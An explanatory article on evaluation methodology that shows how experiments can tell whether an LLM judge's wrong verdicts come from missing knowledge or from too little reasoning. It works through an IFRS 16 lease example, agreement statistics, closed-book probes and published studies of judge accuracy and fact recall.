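# How experiments tell whether an AI judge erred from missing knowledge or from too little deliberation

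## What does it mean to say that an AI judge erred for lack of knowledge or for lack of thought?

Language models are programs that respond to text with text. Developers test a model by asking it a set of questions and grading its answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model to grade. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). The grading model is the judge, and the answer it grades, usually written by another model, is the candidate answer.

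An AI judge can get a verdict wrong because it lacks knowledge or because it doesn't think enough. For example, it may misgrade an answer about lease accounting because it doesn't know the relevant rule, or because it knows the rule but fails to count the months in the lease. Both errors look the same on a score sheet, so it takes an experiment to tell them apart.

### The judge, the key and the thinking budget

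*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes judging as a function. It takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference, and returns a result, an explanation and sometimes advice on how to improve the answer. In pointwise grading, the judge grades one answer ("is this translation correct?"). In pairwise grading, it compares two ("which summary is better?"). The two formats can produce conflicting results. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 when grading them separately, then prefer the second when it sees both.

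In reference-based grading, the judge sees a known correct answer, called the key. In reference-free grading, it sees only the question and the candidate answer. Li and colleagues note that reference-free grading works poorly in fields where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the judge having to supply its own standard when it has no key to compare the answer with. They model such a judge as privately solving the question and then checking whether the candidate agrees. They restrict the model to questions with a single right answer, and they grant that a judge can catch some wrong answers without solving the question, by checking the units or one step in a proof.

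The thinking budget is the amount of reasoning a judge may produce before its verdict. Experimenters set it with an effort level, a limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models write) or a number of samples. For instance, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, let each judge reason in writing, ran every judgment five times and took the majority verdict. Such a vote removes slips that occur in a minority of runs but keeps those that occur in most, so two budgets that use the same amount of computation may not correct the same errors.

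### How to count a judge's mistakes

A judge that grades 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones might reject 6 of the correct answers and accept 10 of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is then 6 in 60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. Many papers call these the false negative and false positive rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that neither rate is trivial for current judges, yet most evaluation pipelines still treat the verdicts as true or correct them with rules of thumb.

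Cohen's kappa measures agreement between judge and human graders after a correction for luck:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge's verdicts were independent of the true labels. In the batch above, the judge agrees with the true labels on 84% of answers. It passes 64% of answers, and 60% are labeled correct, so p_e is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528 and kappa is about 0.66. The correction for chance matters most in lopsided batches. If 90 answers in 100 are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

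The third measure, AUC, suits judges that give scores. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. If three correct answers score 9, 7 and 5 and two wrong ones score 6 and 4, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) uses the same idea for a judge that ranks pools of eight answers. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, Chen and colleagues show that the AUC reduces to ½ × (1 + share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed), which for the batch of 100 is ½ × (1 + 0.90 − 0.25) = 0.825. AUC does not depend on the pass mark, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high has the same AUC even though it accepts more wrong answers.

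All of these either count wrong verdicts or are calculated from that count, so an error from missing knowledge counts the same as one from too little deliberation.

### A lease of telephones

Krumdick and colleagues wrote a test called BFF-Bench, 160 questions on business and finance in 80 two-turn conversations, each with an answer key from a human expert. One conversation concerns IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The first question is how the standard treats short-term or low-value leased assets, and with what restrictions. The second is how a lease affects Abigail's financial statements for the year to 31 December 2023. She leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from 1 April 2023, and pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025.

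The key spreads the rentals evenly over the lease:

- ($3,000 + $9,000 + $9,000) / 2 years = $10,500 a year
- $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875, the expense for April to December
- $7,875 − $3,000 already paid = $4,875, which Abigail accrues as a further expense

The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on a fact that the second question leaves out. IFRS 16 *Leases* ordinarily requires a lessee to record an asset for the right to use the leased item and a liability for the present value of the remaining payments. The standard exempts leases of twelve months or less and leases of low-value assets, such as telephones, one of its own examples. Abigail's two-year term rules out the first exemption, so the answer depends on the second. A judge that doesn't know about that exemption will expect quite different accounts. At a borrowing rate of 5%, for example, it would expect an initial liability of about $16,735,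 an initial asset of about $19,735, and roughly $8,028 in depreciation and interest for the nine months.

### Two kinds of error, defined by their remedy

A knowledge-bound error is a wrong verdict that the missing facts would correct with the thinking budget unchanged, but that more thinking alone would not. Suppose a candidate answers a lease question with an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is accrued, and the judge fails the answer because it shows no right-of-use asset. More thinking would only lead the judge to calculate a present value more carefully. One sentence explaining that a lessee can choose not to recognize a right-of-use asset when the leased item is of low value would correct the verdict.

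Now suppose the candidate gives $10,500 as the expense for 2023, and a judge that knows the exemption marks the answer correct. The judge checked the annual rental but overlooked that the lease began in April. Telling it about the exemption again would not change the verdict, because the dates it overlooked were already in the question. This error is deliberation-bound, meaning that more thinking would correct it without new information, and added facts alone would not.

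Both definitions classify an error by what would correct it, because how an error looks doesn't reliably show its cause. A judge might write "no right-of-use asset, therefore incorrect" because it never learned the exemption, or because it learned the exemption but didn't recall it.

"Missing facts" means facts such as the exemption, not calculated results such as $7,875. A key contains both the fact and the finished calculation, so if it corrects a verdict, the judge may have lacked the fact, the calculation or both. Krumdick and colleagues say a key helps because it simplifies the task, since the judge no longer has to work out the right answer and can concentrate on comparing. A judge can also receive facts by accident. For second-turn questions in BFF-Bench, the judge sees the whole conversation, so a candidate that listed telephones as low-value assets in its first reply has already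 given the judge the exemption.

"More thinking" is just as relative, since it only means thinking up to the limit the experimenter tried. A judge that still makes an error with twice the thinking budget might not make it with ten times the budget.

The cause of a judge's error determines the remedy. If the judge lacked knowledge, it can be given an answer key or retrieval (a lookup step that fetches relevant documents), or replaced with a larger model that has absorbed more facts. Answer keys take time to write, about an hour per question for BFF-Bench, but they can save money by allowing the use of a smaller judge. With human-written keys, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, agreed better with human graders on single answers than the much larger GPT-4o did with keys it wrote itself, although not on pairs. If the judge deliberated too little, the remedy is a larger thinking budget, which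 adds to the cost of every verdict. Giving that budget to a judge that doesn't know about the exemption produces longer arguments for the wrong accounts.

### Five response types

Many errors fit neither definition. A wrong verdict can respond to the two remedies in five ways, and the lease provides an example of each.

| Response type | Candidate answer | What goes wrong | What corrects the verdict |
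|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | $7,875, correct | The judge has never learned the exemption and fails the answer | The text of the exemption |
| Thinking only | $10,500, wrong | The judge knows the exemption, overlooks the April start and passes the answer | Time to check the dates |
| Either | $7,875, correct | The judge has learned the exemption but does not recall it, and fails the answer | The text of the exemption, or time to recall it |
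| Both together | $7,875, correct | The judge lacks the exemption and would also overlook the April start | The exemption plus time to check the dates |
| Neither | $7,875, correct | The judge fails the answer for some other reason | Something else |

The fourth row is the least obvious. If that judge is told about the exemption but gets no extra time, it expects an answer of $10,500 and still marks the correct answer, $7,875, wrong. If it gets extra time but isn't told about the exemption, it works out a present value but still marks $7,875 wrong. An experimenter who tried the remedies one at a time would therefore classify the error as neither a lack of knowledge nor a lack of thought.

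An experimenter who starts from a wrong verdict can run three further conditions: facts alone, thinking alone, and both. Each ends in a right or wrong verdict, so there are eight possible patterns. The table's five types leave out the three patterns in which at least one remedy works alone but the combination fails, on the assumption that these never occur. A similar assumption appears in medical statistics. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* sets out when data can show that some patients survive only with two protective treatments together, and the inference requires that neither treatment ever harms anyone.

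That is a strong assumption for judges. A hasty judge that does not know the exemption will reject the wrong answer of $10,500 because it includes no right-of-use asset, which is the correct verdict for a bad reason. If the judge is told about the exemption but given no more time, it will accept $10,500, so the added fact produces a false acceptance. An experiment that reports only the change in total accuracy subtracts cases like this from the genuine corrections, so the reader can't tell how many there were of either.

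### Why an error may have no single cause

Epidemiologists have debated for decades about outcomes with several causes, and their vocabulary fits the two middle cases of the table well. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, uses the example of phenylketonuria, a disorder that causes intellectual disability. The disease requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, so removing either one prevents it. An error that either more knowledge or more thought would fix has the same structure. The verdict went wrong only because the judge lacked both, so the error can't be attributed to just one of them, any more than phenylketonuria can be attributed to genes alone.

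Errors that need both remedies are the reverse, because either shortage alone is enough to cause them. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, use the philosopher David Lewis's definition of redundant causes. Two events are redundant causes if both occur, either alone would have brought about the outcome, and the outcome would not have happened if neither had occurred. They warn that redundancy can make a true cause look like no cause. An experimenter makes this mistake by giving the judge the exemption, seeing no change, and concluding that the judge's ignorance of it was harmless.

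The shares of error "due to" missing knowledge and "due to" too little thought need not add up to 100%. *The causal pie model* borrows an illustration from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The lights in a house need bulbs, wires, closed switches, a grid and a power source. Removing any one of these puts the lights out, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

Judges with the same response type can also err for different reasons. *Unraveling Causality* notes that each patient has exactly one response type but may be at risk from several separate combinations of causes. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* observes that several mechanisms often fit the same effect in the same individual. One judge may fail the $7,875 answer because it has never encountered the low-value exemption. Another may have conflated the two exemptions and believe that only leases of up to twelve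 months qualify. Supplying the text of the standard corrects both errors, so both are of the facts-only type, even though the first judge had a gap in its knowledge and the second held a false belief. This difference hardly matters for choosing a remedy, but it does matter for explaining the judge.

### Wrong verdicts with other causes

Some disagreements between judge and examiner come from neither missing facts nor hurried reasoning, and including them in an experiment will lead researchers to attribute them to the wrong cause.

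The best-studied fault in AI judges is a systematic preference for irrelevant features. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgment bias and separates it from judgment error. A verdict should depend only on how well each answer does the task, so a judge is biased when its verdict changes with something irrelevant, such as length, formatting or the order of the answers, while the quality of the answers stays the same. A judge makes a judgment error when it misjudges the quality itself because its knowledge or reasoning is limited. For example, a judge that accepts an incorrect figure of $10,500 because the answer cites an accounting manual is biased, while one that accepts the same figure in a plain answer because it skipped the dates has made a judgment error.

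Zhou and colleagues do not divide judgment error any further, but their two examples suggest how one might. In one, a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 and 7 times 7 as 36. In the other, the judge accepts a misreading of a sentence about being too shy to break the ice. Hardly any judge can lack the fact that 7 times 7 is 49, so the first error looks like a failure to check, while the second could well be a gap in knowledge of idiom. These are guesses based on how the errors look, and the remedy-based definitions are meant to replace such guesses.

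To measure bias separately from error, Zhou and colleagues start with pairs of answers that the judge ranked correctly, add an irrelevant feature to one or both answers or to the prompt around them, and count how often the verdict becomes wrong. Starting from correct verdicts excludes most questions that were too hard for the judge, though lucky guesses get through. The rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specially for judging. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two of the reasoning models they name, score 11.8% and 12.3%, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not count among them, scores 12.4%. The models also differ in much besides how long they think. But if thinking does reduce bias, any experiment that only raises the thinking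 budget will make a biased verdict look like one caused by too little deliberation.

The label can also be wrong. MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation questions, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of these in mathematics and reasoning and found 15 to be wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when the correct answer is 3. A judge that accepted 3 would have been marked as making a false acceptance, and neither more knowledge nor more thought would have changed that. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cautions that human annotations may not be reliable ground truth either. In Krumdick and colleagues' data, all three annotators agreed on only 54% of items, and the team dropped the 13% with no usable consensus.

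Even in the lease example, the answer key is open to dispute. Under IFRS 16, a lessee may choose the low-value exemption lease by lease, and the question doesn't include whether Abigail chose it. A candidate answer that recognised an asset and a liability would follow the standard's ordinary treatment, though it would have to assume a discount rate, which the question also omits. That answer is wrong according to the key, but a judge that knows the standard thoroughly might accept it, and more facts would make this "error" more likely.

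Finally, the judge and the examiner may hold an answer to different standards. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to fail a whole response if any part of it was wrong. They prompted the judge to identify mistakes and decide whether the response was correct, but did not give it that rule. If a response had the right expense of $7,875 but a mistake in the accrual, the annotators would have to fail it, while a judge that knew the same facts and did the same sums could reasonably pass it. Giving the judge the rule would make the two standards match. But a grading rule is not a fact about leases, so an experimenter has to decide beforehand whether to count an error caused by its absence as a lack of knowledge or a lack of thought.

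When a judge has been given a rule, an error that looks like a difference of standards could come from too little deliberation. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, the judge had instructions to count a single mention of mentoring as evidence of communication skill only if the advertisement elaborated on it or added other cues. The judge still applied fine-grained rules of this kind inconsistently. Because it already had the rule, more thinking might have helped.

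## Does a judge fail on the questions it cannot answer itself?

A judge that lacks the facts it needs to grade an answer should also struggle to answer the question itself. To test this with a closed-book probe, the experimenter asks the judge each question without showing it a candidate answer, an answer key or any documents, then checks whether its verdicts are worse on the questions it got wrong.

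The probe has four steps:

1. Pose the question alone and record the judge's reply.
2. Mark the reply right or wrong against a key.
3. Sort the graded candidate answers into two groups, according to whether the judge answered that question correctly.
4. Compare the judge's agreement with human graders in the two groups.

In the lease example, a judge that replies with an expense of $7,875 passes the probe, and every candidate answer to that question goes into the first group. If it replies with $8,028 of depreciation and interest, it fails, and those candidate answers go into the second group. If the judge's verdicts are much worse in the second group, the experimenter infers that the judge lacked the same thing when grading as when answering.

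### Judges that took the test themselves

Krumdick and colleagues ran this experiment on 200 questions: the 160 in BFF-Bench and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with the faulty answer keys corrected. Six models answered every question, producing 1,200 candidate answers. Three analysts with finance degrees, who could see the human-written key, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure. The team dropped the answers without a usable consensus, which left 1,036 single answers and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

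Five of the six models then acted as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, did not reliably produce verdicts in the required format. Because the judges had already answered the questions as candidates, the analysts' marks on those answers also served as the results of the probe. GPT-4o answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly, and Yi 1.5 34B answered 84, the fewest of the five judges.

Each judge graded under three conditions: with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with a human-written one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts.

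| Judge | Format | Answered correctly: none | Self | Human | Answered wrongly: none | Self | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Single | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Single | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Single | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Single | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
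| GPT-4o | Pairs | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Pairs | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | Pairs | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Pairs | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Pairs | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When GPT-4o grades single answers without a reference, its kappa is 0.46 on questions it answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it did not. Llama 3.3 70B and Phi 4 have wider gaps. Judges that privately solve the question and then compare answers, as in Chen and colleagues' model, would produce this pattern. But Yi grades single answers no better when it got the question right, and the same is true of Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs. Those two judges grade badly even when they can answer the question, so something other than missing knowledge must be causing many of their errors.

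The figures for the second group are rough because GPT-4o failed at most 61 questions, and the 95% interval around the group's 0.21 runs from 0.09 to 0.33. Still, giving the judge a human-written reference raises the 0.21 to 0.67 and closes the gap between the groups. A judge that has the key can therefore grade the questions GPT-4o failed, though the key contains both the facts and the worked solution.

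Krumdick and colleagues tested whether any reference would help a judge by giving it something to compare with, using the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a key taken at random from another question, and 0.69 with the right human-written key. GPT-4o's own answers, which the analysts had confirmed as correct, gave 0.61, which was not significantly different from the result with human-written keys. Keys that people had edited to be wrong lowered kappa to 0.21, because the judges then rejected many correct answers. So the benefit comes from a correct reference, whoever wrote it. Simple text matching doesn't explain this benefit. On pairs, the best method that just picked the answer most similar to the key reached 0.38, while Yi, the worst judge with a human-written key, reached 0.50.

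These numbers are from the first version of the paper, dated March 2025. Krumdick and colleagues have since released the individual labels with a citation dated 2026, so a later version may report different figures. All five judges are models from 2024, and none had the long built-in reasoning that later models use.

### Two flaws in the comparison between groups

Kappa can differ between two groups even if the judge is equally good in both. In the earlier batch of 100 answers, 60 of them correct, the judge had a kappa of 0.66. With the same error rates and 90 correct answers, its kappa would be 0.50. Questions that GPT-4o answered correctly are probably easier for the other candidates too, so the groups probably contain different shares of correct answers. One sign of this is that GPT-4o's kappa on all single answers together is 0.48, higher than in either group alone.

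The results on pairs avoid this problem because every pair contains exactly one correct answer. GPT-4o, Llama and Phi 4 still grade much better on the questions they answered correctly, so the statistic alone does not explain the gap.

The other flaw is that the judges graded their own answers as well as other models'. When a judge has failed a question, its own answer is one of the wrong ones, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges mark their own wrong answers as correct more often than they do other models' wrong answers. An experimenter could remove a judge's own answers before comparing the groups, but this would also remove some errors that come from missing knowledge. A judge without knowledge of the low-value exemption will answer $8,028 and then mark that answer as correct, even if it doesn't favor its own work.

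### A reference with no outside information

The self-written reference is the most useful condition for distinguishing missing knowledge from too little deliberation. The judge answers the question first, then grades using its own answer as the reference, so it deliberates more but receives no outside information. Its grading should improve if its errors came from too little deliberation. If they came from missing knowledge, only the human-written reference should help.

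When GPT-4o graded single answers to the questions it had failed, its own reference raised kappa from 0.21 to 0.24, and the human-written one raised it to 0.67. This comparison is biased toward the conclusion that GPT-4o lacked knowledge, because the self-written reference is apparently the same answer that failed the probe, so GPT-4o was grading against a wrong key. The deliberately wrong keys showed that this is harmful in itself. More thinking could also have meant a second attempt at the question or a check of the dates in the lease, and either might have produced the right answer.

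Qwen's results show that this condition can be misleading. When Qwen graded single answers to questions it had failed, its own wrong references raised its kappa from 0.13 to 0.29. This is probably because a wrong reference makes a judge stricter, and strictness helps when most of the candidate answers are wrong. Strictness doesn't help a judge choose between two answers, and on pairs Qwen's kappa fell from 0.16 to 0.09. All five judges did worse on such pairs with their own references than with none, although the intervals overlap.

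The result is clearer on the questions the judges could answer. When each judge graded pairs of answers using a reference it had written itself, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78, Llama's from 0.48 to 0.74 and Phi 4's from 0.60 to 0.83. A human-written reference raised Phi 4's kappa no further. These judges already knew enough to grade many of the pairs they got wrong, so those errors did not come from missing knowledge. The same change did little for grading single answers, and Llama's kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

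### GPT-4 misgraded problems it could solve

Researchers had noticed errors of this kind two years earlier. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but misgraded after seeing two candidate answers, because wrong answers misled it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had a similar weakness.

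In a test of this problem, GPT-4 compared answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten mathematics questions. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 trials. A trial counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| What GPT-4 did | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Graded with the ordinary prompt | 14 |
| Solved the problem first, with the candidate answers in view | 6 |
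| Solved the problem separately, then graded with its own solution as the reference | 3 |

GPT-4 received no outside information in any of these conditions, so it had the knowledge to avoid at least 11 of the 14 failures. The table also shows that the amount of thinking isn't the only thing that matters. When GPT-4 solved the problem with the candidate answers in view, it often copied their mistakes into its own solution. Solving the problem separately prevented this.

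Ten questions are too few to show how common such failures were, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The method also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and GPT-4 itself wrote the faulty MT-Bench keys.

A judge that passes the closed-book probe can still grade badly, but missing knowledge is then an unlikely cause of its errors, unless its answer to the probe was a lucky guess. A failed probe is harder to interpret.

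### Hard questions are hard to answer and hard to grade

The probe finds a correlation between failing to answer a question and misgrading answers to it. A long question about consolidated accounts may be hard to answer because it has many parts, and answers to it may be hard to grade for the same reason. A judge could then do badly at both even if its failure to answer did not harm its grading.

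One way to control for a question's difficulty is to compare judges on the same question. Suppose GPT-4o answered a question correctly and Llama did not. If both then graded the same candidate answers, the question's difficulty cannot explain why one graded less accurately. GPT-4o might still be the better judge in general, so the experimenter would also need to check whether Llama grades more accurately than GPT-4o on questions that only Llama answered correctly.

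A second remedy is to keep the model and the question fixed and sample many replies. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study a related question, whether false statements in a model's reasoning lead to wrong final answers. They sampled 100 replies per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, then used the same model with web search to check each fact stated in the reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, the model answered correctly 71.1% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false.

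Hard questions widen that gap because they lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. The team therefore compared replies to the same question, plotting the success rate with false facts against the rate without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. If the line passes through the origin, a question with a 70% success rate without false facts would have a rate of about 60% with them. That difference of about 10 points is far smaller than the 39 points in the pooled data. The gap between Krumdick and colleagues' two groups might shrink in the same way.

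### Failing the sum while knowing the rule

A judge can fail the closed-book probe without lacking any facts. BFF-Bench questions deliberately combine financial knowledge with calculation. A judge that knows the low-value exemption but overlooks the April start will reply $10,500, and the probe will group it with a judge that does not know the exemption. Because the analysts' marking is all-or-nothing, a judge could also fail the probe for getting the accrual wrong, even when the candidate's only mistake was in the expense.

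The remedy is to ask about each component separately. For the lease, the experimenter could ask:

- For which leases does IFRS 16 permit a simplified treatment?
- Does a telephone count as a low-value asset under IFRS 16?
- How many months of 2023 does a lease that began on 1 April cover?

The first two questions test facts, and the third tests a step in the calculation. If a judge answers all three correctly but replies $10,500 to the full question, it knew the parts but failed to combine them. If it fails the first question, it may not know the rule. The two-turn format of BFF-Bench happens to contain a component probe of this kind, since Abigail first asks about the rule and then asks for it to be applied.

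The questions have to be worded neutrally. "Does IFRS 16 exempt low-value assets?" gives away the fact it is supposed to test, and a judge that answers yes to everything will pass. Each question also needs its own session, separate from the grading, because the answer to one may remind the judge of the answer to another, and a question asked in the same conversation as the grading may change the verdict. The experimenter may also overlook a piece of knowledge the grading requires. For example, a judge may pass all three lease questions and still grade incorrectly because it doesn't know how to accrue an expense.

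### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

If a judge cannot state the exemption, a component probe does not show whether the judge never learned it or learned it but cannot retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They tested 13 models on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without thinking.

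To test whether a model had stored a fact, the team showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. This resembles how the model would have seen the fact in training. The team did not allow thinking here, since a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. To test whether the model could retrieve the fact, they asked four questions without the article, using two wordings in each of two directions. A question in one direction might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a question in the other might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

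The model answered each question eight times. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers, its grade on question *q* was:

g(q) = c / (c + i)

A grade above 0.5 counted as a pass. The model counted as having stored a fact if it passed at least one of the two tests with the article, and as knowing the fact if it passed all four questions without the article.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. Gemma3 1B lacked 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27B version. If the same holds for judges, a failed component probe is good evidence of missing knowledge in a small judge but much weaker evidence in a large one.

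The two definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat. A model counts as having stored a fact after one success but as knowing it only after four, so a model that answers three of the four questions correctly still counts as failing to retrieve the fact. Wikipedia is also a favorable source because models train on it heavily. Calderon and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other material, and models could well be less familiar with the details of accounting standards.

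But the size of the gap also depends on how familiar the facts are, which doesn't follow from the definitions. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without thinking, it could retrieve 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read pages.

### Recognizing an answer without being able to produce it

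Unlike a model that answers questions, a judge sees a candidate answer, which may be correct, and recognizing a correct answer can be easier than producing one. GPT-5 retrieved 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers instead, the reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. A judge may therefore fail to answer a question in a closed-book test and still correctly grade an answer to it.

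Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a similar difference in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They then calculated how often the model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, which is the idea behind AUC applied to a single question. They compared several ways of scoring, including:

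- how likely the model was to generate the answer
- how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct
- the output of a small classifier trained to read correctness from the model's internal activity

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to generate "BMW" than any other answer. Two of the six answers compared were correct, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer scored higher in three of these pairs by likelihood of generation, in five by the "True" score, and in all eight by the classifier.

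The "True" score, which comes closest to what a judge does, beat the likelihood of generation for every model and every type of question, and the classifier did better still. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A closed-book probe would show no sign that the model knew these answers, however often the experimenter repeated it. The classifier requires access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer can use it on a closed commercial judge.

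### Sampling more than once

Krumdick and colleagues had one closed-book answer per model and question, but took a majority of five runs for each verdict. A single answer can be wrong by bad luck. Repeated sampling reduces the problem, and researchers usually report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is:

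pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If a judge gives the right answer in 3 of 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 3% and its pass@10 is about 27%. An experiment that gave this judge only one attempt would almost certainly have classified it as not knowing the answer.

Repeated attempts also let a model succeed by guessing. On a yes-or-no question, nearly any model will be right at least once in ten attempts. The method works best with questions that have many plausible answers, such as the name of a person or an amount of money. A high pass@k also doesn't mean the judge can tell which of its answers is right, so it could still use a wrong one when it grades.

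### Probing with and without thinking

Thinking does more than help models work through steps, since it also greatly changes the results when a probe tests one simple fact. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think at length, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know without thinking. For facts the models had not stored, it recovered at most about 20%. With thinking, the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro did not know fell to 11% or 12%.

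To investigate the reason, Gekhman and colleagues in *Thinking to Recall* used three models that can run with thinking on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, in some cases almost doubling it. Questions labeled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests most of the gain came from better recall.

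Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the model writes while thinking. The team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to help. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

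The content of the thinking helped as well. Gemini-2.5-Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. The model then named the king correctly, while meaningless text of similar length did not help. Across both sets of questions, the model was more accurate with the recalled facts than with meaningless text.

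These results help to explain why some wrong verdicts respond to either remedy: more thinking can retrieve a stored rule, and a paragraph of IFRS 16 can remind the judge of it. A probe run both with and without thinking can help to identify such errors. For a judge that failed the $7,875 answer because it contained no right-of-use asset, the results would suggest the following:

| When asked about the exemption alone, the judge | Likely reason for the wrong verdict | Remedy to try first |
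|---|---|---|
| States it without thinking | It did not apply a rule it could easily retrieve | More thinking |
| States it only with thinking | It had stored the rule but could not readily retrieve it | More thinking, or the text of the rule |
| Never states it, but picks it from a list | It had stored the rule, or made a good guess | The text of the rule |
| Neither states it nor picks it from a list | It probably never learned the rule | The text of the rule |

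A judge may be able to recall a fact even if it fails to state it with thinking switched on. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four models that already reason before they answer. Recall improved slightly on both sets of questions, by 1.1% and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the same words did not help on mathematics problems. The models evidently weren't reasoning about facts as well as they could.

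None of these studies tested what a judge recalls while grading another model's answer, and that answer can change what the judge retrieves. If the candidate calls the telephones low-value assets, that may remind the judge of an exemption it couldn't state in a separate probe. If the candidate confidently calculates a present value, the judge may follow it and never think of an exemption it could have stated a moment earlier, much as GPT-4 followed wrong solutions to problems it could solve. An experimenter could ask about the exemption in the same conversation, right after the verdict, but the judge might then try to justify the verdict it had just given.

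## How far does the ability to answer limit the ability to grade?

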